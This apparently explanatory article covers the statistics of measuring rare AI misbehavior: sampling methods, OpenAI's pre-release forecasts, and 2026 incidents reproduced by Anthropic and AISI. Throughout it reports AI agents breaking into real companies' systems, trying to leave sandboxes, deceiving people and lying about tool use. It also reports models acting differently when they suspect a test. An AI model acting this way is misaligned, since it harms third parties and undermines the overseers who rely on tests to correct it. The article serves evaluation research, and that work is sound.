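The vote is a serious obstacle to using these results for rare misbehavior. It removes occasional errors and leaves only inputs that the model gets wrong about half the time or more. An input with an elicitation probability of 1% would almost never fail a vote of 16, but in deployment it would produce the behavior about once in every 100 runs. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well without voting, when failures are harder to tie to particular inputs.

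The title also overstates what the experiments achieved. Most of the failure rates they measured precisely were 0.01% or higher. For model-problem pairs with no failures in a million trials, they gave only an upper limit of 0.00053%, which plain sampling also gives. The search must find at least a few failures before it can identify where they occur. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a first round of 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no failures.

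### Rewriting outputs step by step

Physicists have a similar problem when they simulate rare events such as a liquid starting to freeze. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also presented at ICML, borrowed one of their solutions, *transition path sampling*. It needs a numerical score φ(o) that says how close an output is to the behavior of interest. The method then samples from a tilted version of the model's distribution,

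P_β(o) ∝ P(o) e^(βφ(o)),

where a larger β puts more emphasis on high-scoring outputs.

To sample from this distribution, the computer starts with an ordinary output, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. The new output replaces the old one if it scores higher, and replaces it with probability e^(−βd) if it scores lower by d. In an example from the slides by Dorman and colleagues, the text "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling" scores 2.26 for complexity and a proposed replacement scores 0.91. With β = 0.1, the computer would accept the replacement with probability e^(−0.1 × 1.35) ≈ 0.87. Because the model writes each new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of this rule, apart from a correction for length.

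After thousands of such steps at several values of β, the researcher reweights the results to recover the original distribution, as in importance sampling.

Dorman and colleagues tried this on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, estimating how often its 100-token outputs would be very hard to read. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, about 8 million generations were enough to reach outputs that they estimate would occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Direct sampling with a similar number of tokens found few or no outputs in that range. However, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates in the far tail by almost their full size, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

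Many of the "hardest to read" texts were nonsense rather than complex prose, such as the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the readability formula counts as a very long word. A sampler that favors high-scoring outputs will also favor outputs that score high by mistake. If the same method were applied to misbehavior, with scores from a model grader, the sampler might well collect the grader's false positives.

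The score also has to change gradually. If every clean output scores 0 and every harmful one scores 1, the score doesn't show which clean outputs are closer to harmful ones, so the sampler will find a harmful output only by chance. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother measure that correlates with the behavior. For an agent that misuses a password, that might be a scale that rises as the agent notices the password, considers using it, tests it and logs in.

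### Long agent runs and outside researchers

None of these experiments involved an agent working for hours with tools, and several needed access that only a model's developer has.

| Method | Long agent runs | Researchers with only a programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs | Only if the proposal differs from the target at a few tokens | Rarely, because they need the target's probability for text that another model wrote |
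| Ten-point forecast | Possible but expensive, since each scenario needs many runs | Yes, by repeated sampling |
| Activation methods | Untested beyond single tokens | No |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Yes, if failures cluster in known kinds of scenario | Yes |
| Path sampling | Only with a gradual score and a restorable environment | Yes, if they can resume a run from a chosen point |

Tool use need not prevent importance sampling. A website's response affects the probability of a run equally under the proposal and target models, so it cancels out of the weight. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations, in which the user's replies cancel, but they did not test it. Run length is a greater difficulty. If the proposal differs slightly from the target at every token, the weights for runs of 100,000 tokens would be too unstable to use. A more promising design would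 sample from the proposal only at a decision point, such as the few dozen tokens after an agent finds a password, and from the target everywhere else.

Other methods are too expensive for now. A ten-point forecast from 1,000 scenarios with 100 runs each takes 100,000 runs, which would cost $20 million at $200 a run. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping inputs early if they are unlikely to reach the top ten, but even a tenth of the runs would cost $2 million. Path sampling needs even more steps and has to restore every file and account at each cut.

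Sampling inputs unevenly is the most practical choice for outsiders and for anyone who studies agents. In the earlier example, 10% of scenario variants have a deadline, and the agent tampers with tests in 1% of runs with a deadline and never otherwise. With variants drawn at random, 10,000 runs yield about ten cases and a relative error of 32%. If the researcher instead uses variants with a deadline for 90% of the runs, those runs yield about 90 cases, each with a weight of 10%/90% = 0.11. The estimate is still 0.1%, but its relative error falls to about 11%, provided that each run uses a fresh variant.

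The remaining runs, which have no deadline, still matter because each has a weight of 90%/10% = 9. One unexpected case of tampering among them would add 0.09 percentage points and nearly double the estimate. If that happens, the researcher should suspect that deadlines are not the only cause and move more of the runs to variants without deadlines.

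## Checking laboratory rates against deployed systems

A laboratory can choose its scenarios well, match the temperature and count every run, and still measure a rate that is wrong for the deployed model. A direct check is to measure the same behavior in the laboratory and in deployment, using the same grader. Outsiders can rarely do this because it requires access to private traffic. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made the most detailed comparison. They forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave, then counted the misbehavior after release.

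### Simulating a deployment

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and write a grader for any that turn up.
4. Freeze all the graders. The share of replies that each one flags is the forecast for that behavior.
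5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies.

The unit is a single reply. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

The study applied the method to four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories of misbehavior tracked, 11 concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

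Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first assumed that each behavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The second, available for nine of the content categories, used OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these prompts far more often than in ordinary use, so the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales between past test results and past production rates, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's test results into predicted production rates.

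#### The preregistration and its corrections

On March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, the team registered its forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until April 21, so the revised forecasts were still blind to the outcome, although the team made them after deployment.

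After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the challenging-prompts forecasts, and a transcription error had led the registration to list GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
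| Forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March 6 forecasts were true predictions, and they did not significantly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since the mistyped number had made their method look better.

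### How good the forecasts were

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

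The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, which nobody could have learned from the old rates. It did worst on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a steep fall in this behavior, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the predicted level. Based on the forecast, someone trying to reproduce the behavior from random conversations would have planned about 176,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At the actual production rate, 8,500 would have been enough.

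Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation reflects stable differences between the categories. For example, ChatGPT fabricates facts far more often than it praises extremists, whichever version is running. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates used as forecasts. The median error is roughly 1.5-fold for both, but the largest error is 21-fold for the simulation and fivefold for the old rates.

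The registered test against the old rates found no improvement either. It scored a forecast p by how improbable it made the observed counts. For rare behaviors, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

q ln(q/p) − q + p,

where q is the real rate. With both rates expressed per 100,000 replies, the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking costs 73, and the 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts costs 105, because fabrication is so much more common. Three categories decided the result. The simulation gained on lying about tools, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and lost again on calculator hacking, while the other 17 nearly balanced out. So the test is weak evidence in either direction, and it says very little about the rarest behaviors.

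The simulation did better in categories whose rates had changed more. Its estimates were closer to GPT-5.4's rates than GPT-5.2's rates were in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between the two models, and in three of the nine that changed less.

It also correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common in 84% of cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, across all the releases. On the subset where challenging prompts were available, it was right in 92% of cases (12 of 13), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' failures were ties, because no model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts and the test therefore predicted no change. Excluding those three cases, the lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

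It is easier to predict whether a rate will rise or fall than to predict the rate itself, because a constant error cancels out when two rates are compared. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14 to 25 per 100,000, and the real rate rose from 18 to 39. Both simulated rates were too low, but the simulation correctly predicted an increase.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its method can be expected to measure. Most incidents that people want to reproduce are probably rarer than that.

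### Where the error came from

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the laboratory doesn't run the model the way the product does. Williams and colleagues separated these by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own production traffic. The model and the conversations are then the same in both places, so any gap beyond sampling error must come from the laboratory's setup. In symbols,

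real rate / forecast = (real rate / same-model rate) × (same-model rate / forecast),

where the same-model rate is what the laboratory measures when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.4's conversations, and the forecast is what it measures when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's. The first factor is the error from the setup. The second is the error from using older conversations.

These two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 real replies, and the laboratory measures a rate of 10 per 100,000 on the model's own traffic and 20 on older traffic. The setup makes the rate four times too low and the older conversations make it twice too high, so the forecast is too low by only a factor of two. A laboratory that checked only the final forecast would think its setup was off by a factor of two when it was off by a factor of four.

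For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the setup. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The old conversations can therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the setup for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was sampling replies through different software than ChatGPT uses, a mismatch they have since fixed.

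The field rate also changed over time. In the median category, it varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this weekly variation may be due to changes in ChatGPT's hidden instructions. Williams and colleagues had drawn their conversations from a long period of past traffic, but their later analysis suggests that using only the most recent traffic might have been better.

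### The same-model check in other reproductions

If a laboratory reruns an incident 3,000 times without reproducing the misbehavior, the behavior may be rarer than the laboratory thought, or the laboratory's copy of the product may suppress it. The laboratory can distinguish between these explanations by resampling the deployed model on its ordinary traffic, but not from the 3,000 runs alone.

To check its rates against the deployed system, the laboratory takes a random sample of sessions from the deployment in which the incident occurred, cuts each at a random point, and lets the same model version continue. It then grades the original and new continuations in the same way. The sessions have to be ordinary ones, because a transcript selected for its bad ending will look worse than its resamples even if the setup is perfect, for the same reason that an incident doesn't count as a trial.

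The misbehavior is usually too rare to compare directly, since distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs on each side. But researchers can compare common actions that lead up to it, such as retrying a failed login or giving up on a task. If the agent retries in 20% of real sessions, about 1,100 sessions on each side give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. A clear difference in these common actions is a good reason to distrust the laboratory's figure for anything rare. Agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is right, because a setup can reproduce common actions and still lack the unusual error message that triggers the misbehavior.

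A forecaster can run the check before the new model is released, using the current model and its traffic. A large gap between the laboratory and deployed rates is a warning that the next forecast may also be inaccurate. The check won't reveal grading errors that affect both rates equally, or show how people will use the new model.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents make the setup problem much worse, because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues tested a partial solution on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of sessions that GPT-5.4 had completed. A separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, writing the response that each command would probably have produced.

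They gave this simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical response, including any temporary failure
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could actually execute commands
- a searchable collection of tool responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, they gave a detector, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated endings in random order and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without the aids, the detector mistook it for the real ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, compared with 50% for a perfect simulation. Each aid also helped on its own.

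This is encouraging, but a detector can fail to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones even when the simulator gets a rare rate badly wrong. If one simulated session in 1,000 contained an obvious flaw and the rest were perfect, the detector's accuracy would rise only from 50% to 50.05%, yet that one session could contain all the misbehavior. The team had also tuned the simulator against this detector over eight rounds, so a different or stronger detector might do better.

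In a more relevant check, GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, and the rates of misaligned behavior were, according to OpenAI, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. In the simulated sessions, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The published results do not compare these simulated rates with GPT-5.5's own traffic after release, so the method's forecasts for agents are less well tested than those for chat.

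The sample also left out sessions for which the full state of the code was unavailable. The original session is a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different path, as an agent that breaks into an outside system probably has.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside a company can try the same method on public data. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Forecasts based on this data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The researchers correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

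Most outsiders also can't see a model's written reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader recognize dishonesty. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. Six of the categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, are closely tied to tool use, and their forecast errors were about 37 times as large as those of the rest. This is not surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The chats still elicited calculator hacking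 from GPT-5.1 at close to its production rate, even though the behavior did not exist when people wrote them.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a GPT-5.4 grader found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behavior, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults. In either case, the two methods could agree on rank and still both give the wrong rates.

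Data from real agents would be a better starting point. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organization Transluce's own work. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 misrepresented completed work in only 0.26% of replies, but this rate is per reply, while Zhang's rates are per session. If a session had ten replies, each with an independent 0.26% risk, about 2.6% of sessions would contain at least one case.

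### When the model suspects a test

Even a faithful copy of the product can give the wrong rate if the model detects that it is not running in the real product. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 using real traffic, simulated traffic, and conventional tests ranging from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to elicit deception.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
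|---|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the run as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6-fold of real traffic | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning discusses how it is overseen | 0.12% | within 2.6-fold of real traffic | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that classified each finished run. The first row therefore shows whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and the other two show whether the topic of testing came up unprompted. The detector seemed to rely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Simulated conversations mostly lack such cues because they begin with real people's messages.

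More recent models much more often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. This figure doesn't show how far the measured rates are off, because a model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. But the test contained almost no runs in which the model didn't consider it.

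#### Why more runs do not help

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability pₐ when it suspects a test and pᵤ when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in a share a of laboratory runs and a share b of real ones, then

laboratory rate − field rate = (a − b)(pₐ − pᵤ).

The number of runs doesn't appear in this formula. For n independent runs, the expected squared error of the measured rate is

(a − b)²(pₐ − pᵤ)² + r(1 − r)/n,

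where r is the laboratory rate. Additional runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it isn't suspicious and in 0.1% when it is, and that it is suspicious in 96% of laboratory runs and 5% of field runs. The laboratory rate is then 0.136% and the field rate 0.955%, about seven times as high. The interval estimated from laboratory runs will be about 0.11% to 0.16% after 100,000 runs and 0.13% to 0.14% after a million. More laboratory runs narrow the interval around the wrong rate, so readers who judge a result by its precision will trust it more.

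Keeping only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test is a poor solution. With 96% of runs excluded, getting 2,995 usable ones takes about 75,000 runs. The remaining runs may also be unusual, for example because the agent never reached the tempting part of the scenario. And a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. In UK AISI's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models had managed this only for problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes.

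Models can also suspect a simulation in deployment, so b is not zero. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and that it had also done this when the people were real. They advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

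#### Which way the bias goes

The usual worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested, which would make laboratory rates too low. Some experiments support this. In one, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Suppressing features may have other effects too, so this alone doesn't prove that reduced awareness caused the increase in misbehavior.

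A simpler experiment changes only the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, changed little (from 57% to 53%). This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the fivefold change is larger than most of the forecasting errors in OpenAI's study, and a same-model check on Fable 5.1 would not have predicted it.

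Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite bias. They studied how OpenAI's agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, and compared safety tests with similar decisions in production. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests, so laboratory rates of misbehavior would be too high.

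The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the true purpose and fell substantially when it was told a false one. One plausible reason is that an agent that thinks the test measures persistence will proceed despite a warning it would heed in deployment.

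This may also explain the strong effect of peralice's line, which described the benchmark as measuring agent behavior and so came close to revealing its purpose. In any case, the sign of pₐ − pᵤ depends on the model and on what it infers the evaluators want, so a laboratory cannot assume that its rate is a lower limit.

Developers could measure how evaluation awareness affects a model's behavior and publish the result, but they often don't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 links awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. By cheema's reading, the report gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the measured rates for evaluation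 awareness.

A laboratory can roughly estimate how much signs of a test affect the rate of misbehavior by randomly assigning runs to versions of a scenario with and without a cue that it is a test. If the rates barely differ, the result offers some reassurance, provided that the model wasn't already treating both versions as tests. If it was, an extra cue changes nothing, and the laboratory has to remove cues instead, for example by starting from real sessions. The comparison needs few runs when the behavior is common in the scenario. Telling 34% from 7% takes about 30 runs of each version, while telling 0.34% from 0.07% takes about 4,400.

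## Case reports: reproducing real incidents from 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI separately found that AI agents had acted against real people and companies during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Both then tried to reproduce the behavior in simulation. Between them they published counts from a very large search, several resampling experiments and two sets of rebuilt scenarios.

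### A search through 481 million transcripts

OpenAI disclosed an incident on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on a search through old security tests. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents across six of those runs.

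In August, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts with internet access and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training episodes and evaluations on other subjects. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Three of the incidents were single runs and one consisted of four, for a total of seven runs. In each case, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

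| Denominator | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 security tests that might have reached the internet | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| About 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The top and bottom rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although they are based on nearly the same incidents. The bottom rate is the least useful because in many of its transcripts the model had no outside system to attack, and some are logs of helper agents, which may cover only part of a run.

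Even the first rate is imprecise. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 6 in 141,006 runs from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800. That interval assumes the six runs are independent, but four of them, all by Claude Opus 4.7 against the same company, are near copies of one another. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives a rate of 1 in 47,000, with an interval from 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

The second search recovered all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would recover all four 5% of the time, so this one could have missed about as many as it found. The test was also easy because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like. And the claim covers only incidents of similar or greater severity. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also from Anthropic,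 described examples of other unintended actions by Claude. Such examples show what a model can do, but estimating a rate also requires counting the runs in which nothing happened.

Repeating the tests until an intrusion recurred would have been impractical. At a rate of 1 intrusion in 23,500 runs, a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 70,000 runs, and the runs behind the incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each. On 100 machines, that would take roughly ten months to three years. Anthropic used two faster methods. It resampled from the transcripts, and it built new scenarios and ran them from the start.

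### Continuing from the transcripts

Anthropic cut three of the transcripts just before the model took a harmful step and had the same model regenerate its next turn many times. Mythos 5 took the step in about 77% of these continuations and Opus 4.7 in about 83%. An unreleased research model, the source of the third transcript, took it nearly every time. So the harmful steps were typical of these models at those points. The rates don't measure how often the models would reach such a point.

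The research model's transcript also contained a more reassuring moment. After breaking into another company's system, the model recognized the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anyone who read only the transcript might conclude that this model stops once it realizes that its victim is real. When Anthropic resampled from that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. (Anthropic gives no count, but if it was 11 out of 200, the interval is about 3% to 10%.)

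An earlier event in the same transcript turned out to be typical. The model had tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. A transcript doesn't show which of its events were typical and which were flukes, so researchers who explain an incident from the transcript alone may be explaining a fluke.

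Anthropic points out that two very different models could produce the 5.5% figure. If every stretch of ten actions has a 5.5% chance of stopping the run, regardless of what came before, half of all runs will stop within about 120 actions and 95% within about 530. But if 5.5% of runs stop at once and the rest have settled on continuing, the other 94.5% may never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know which model is closer to the truth. Ten-action continuations can't distinguish them, but longer ones would help.

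Anthropic also chose where to cut by finding where the model had stopped. By then, the model had taken roughly 470 actions on outside systems. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped somewhere along the way 93% of the time. The earlier chances were probably lower, since the model had not yet recognized a real company. Still, it is less surprising that the model stopped at some point in a long attack than that it stopped at one given point.

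#### Other models on the same transcripts

Anthropic then gave the three transcripts to newer models. The table shows how often two of these models declined to take the harmful step on the next turn.

| Model | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

Opus 5 declined every time on one of the three transcripts and almost never on another. Its average, about 49%, is close to its rate on only the third. Continuations of the same transcript resemble each other, so generating thousands more would still cover only three situations.

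Anthropic calls these results an unreliable guide to what the newer models would do, because each model continued from another model's actions and wrote only one turn. Anthropic's next experiments avoided both problems.

### Running rebuilt scenarios from the start

For the rebuilt scenarios, Anthropic used an automated auditor, a language model that simulates the user and the environment, including the output of each command. In one group of scenarios, the only solution to a security exercise lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the tested model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

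| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 75% to 87% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 26% to 41% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 24% to 39% |

The intervals assume 150 independent runs of each model. If the 150 were, say, 30 exercises repeated five times, with a correlation of 0.3 between repeats, they would provide only as much information as about 68 independent runs, and the interval for Mythos 5 would widen to between 71% and 89%. Either way, Mythos 5 is clearly worse than the other two. 150 runs of each model are too few to rank the other two, because telling 31% from 33% takes about 8,500 runs of each.

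Opus 5 never took the harmful step when it continued Mythos 5's transcript, yet it did something severely harmful in nearly a third of these runs. The two results are compatible because the first measures a single decision in a single situation, while the second counts severe harm at any point in a whole run.

The ranking of models also changed between scenarios. A second group of rebuilt scenarios tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox, the closed environment they work in, when they could not finish a coding task inside it. Anthropic's chart for this group shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%), although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as its worst production model across all the replications. In the security exercises, Sonnet 4.6 had scored 27%.

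#### An auditor that adapts

Anthropic is cautious about the absolute rates partly because the auditor responds to what the model does. A model that declines one temptation may face a new one a few turns later, whereas a fixed scenario presents the same temptation in every run.

Suppose a model gives in to any one temptation with a probability of 5%, and the auditor fits ten into a run. The chance that the model gives in at least once is

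1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

A second model that misbehaves at 20% of temptations does so at least once in 89% of runs. It is four times as likely as the first model to misbehave at each temptation, but only 2.2 times as likely to misbehave over a run. An adaptive auditor can therefore shrink the ratio between two models' rates while raising both. This is a problem because ratios usually carry over from the laboratory better than differences do. A more skilled auditor would also raise the rates with no change in the models, so a laboratory that compares models over time has to keep the auditor fixed.

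Adaptive auditors are still a good way to find out whether a model can be made to do something. To measure how often it does, a laboratory can turn the situations the auditors found into fixed scenarios and run those.

#### Models that were right about the simulation

Anthropic's other main reason for caution is that the models often judged, correctly, that the setting was simulated. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated the whole environment as fake. In the remaining 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

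If a model does harm only when it judges that it is in a simulation, its rate of harm in the field depends on how often it makes that judgment there. For example, a model that judges 60% of laboratory runs to be simulated and does harm in half of those has a laboratory rate of 30%. OpenAI has reported a rate of 0.76% for simulation awareness in internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. If that figure applied to this model, its field rate would be 0.38%, and the rarity of impossible tasks in the field would lower it further.

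Applying this discount everywhere would be a mistake, however. The research model decided that its surroundings were a replica in 75% of replays, although it had been on the real internet. In the situations that lead to incidents, models may believe they are in a simulation about as often as they do in the laboratory.

### Eight models at zero

The third rebuilt scenario was a simplified version of the incident OpenAI had disclosed, in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight Claude models tested carried out the attack in any version Anthropic ran.

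Anthropic does not report how many runs produced these zeros, but there is some indication in its chart. The chart includes a ninth model, a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack. This variant attacked in 38% of runs, with an error bar from roughly 26% to 52%, which matches the Wilson interval for 19 attacks in 50 runs. If each of the other eight models also had about 50 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on each model's true attack rate. Pooling the eight models gives about 400 runs without an attack and an upper limit of about 0.75%, but that limit applies only to their average rate in this one kind of scenario.

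A limit of 6% still allows for a model that attacks in 1 of every 100 such runs. Such a model would have a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without an attack.

The ninth model serves as a positive control, a case in which the experimenter expects the behavior and checks that it appears. Without it, the other eight models' zeros could mean that the attack was impossible in the simulation or that the grader could not recognize it. The ninth model's 38% rules out both explanations. It does not show that the scenario would elicit the misconduct from an ordinary model that is capable of it elsewhere. The zeros are also not a failed reproduction, because the original incident involved OpenAI's models and all nine of these were Claude models.

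### Nine runs out of 43

The rate was far higher in AISI's incident. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system, and a review of the exercise followed. AISI found ten affected runs, nine of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 23, 2026) gives the same figure.

| Model | Affected runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
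| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% to 8% |

The five other models had about nine runs each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, so these results do not show that any one of those models is safer than Mythos 5.

The interval for Mythos 5 is too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions it catalogued to one sustained line of activity. If this dependence halved the effective number of runs, the interval would run from 9% to 42%. In the extreme case where one run set off the other eight, the nine runs would contain only one independent case.

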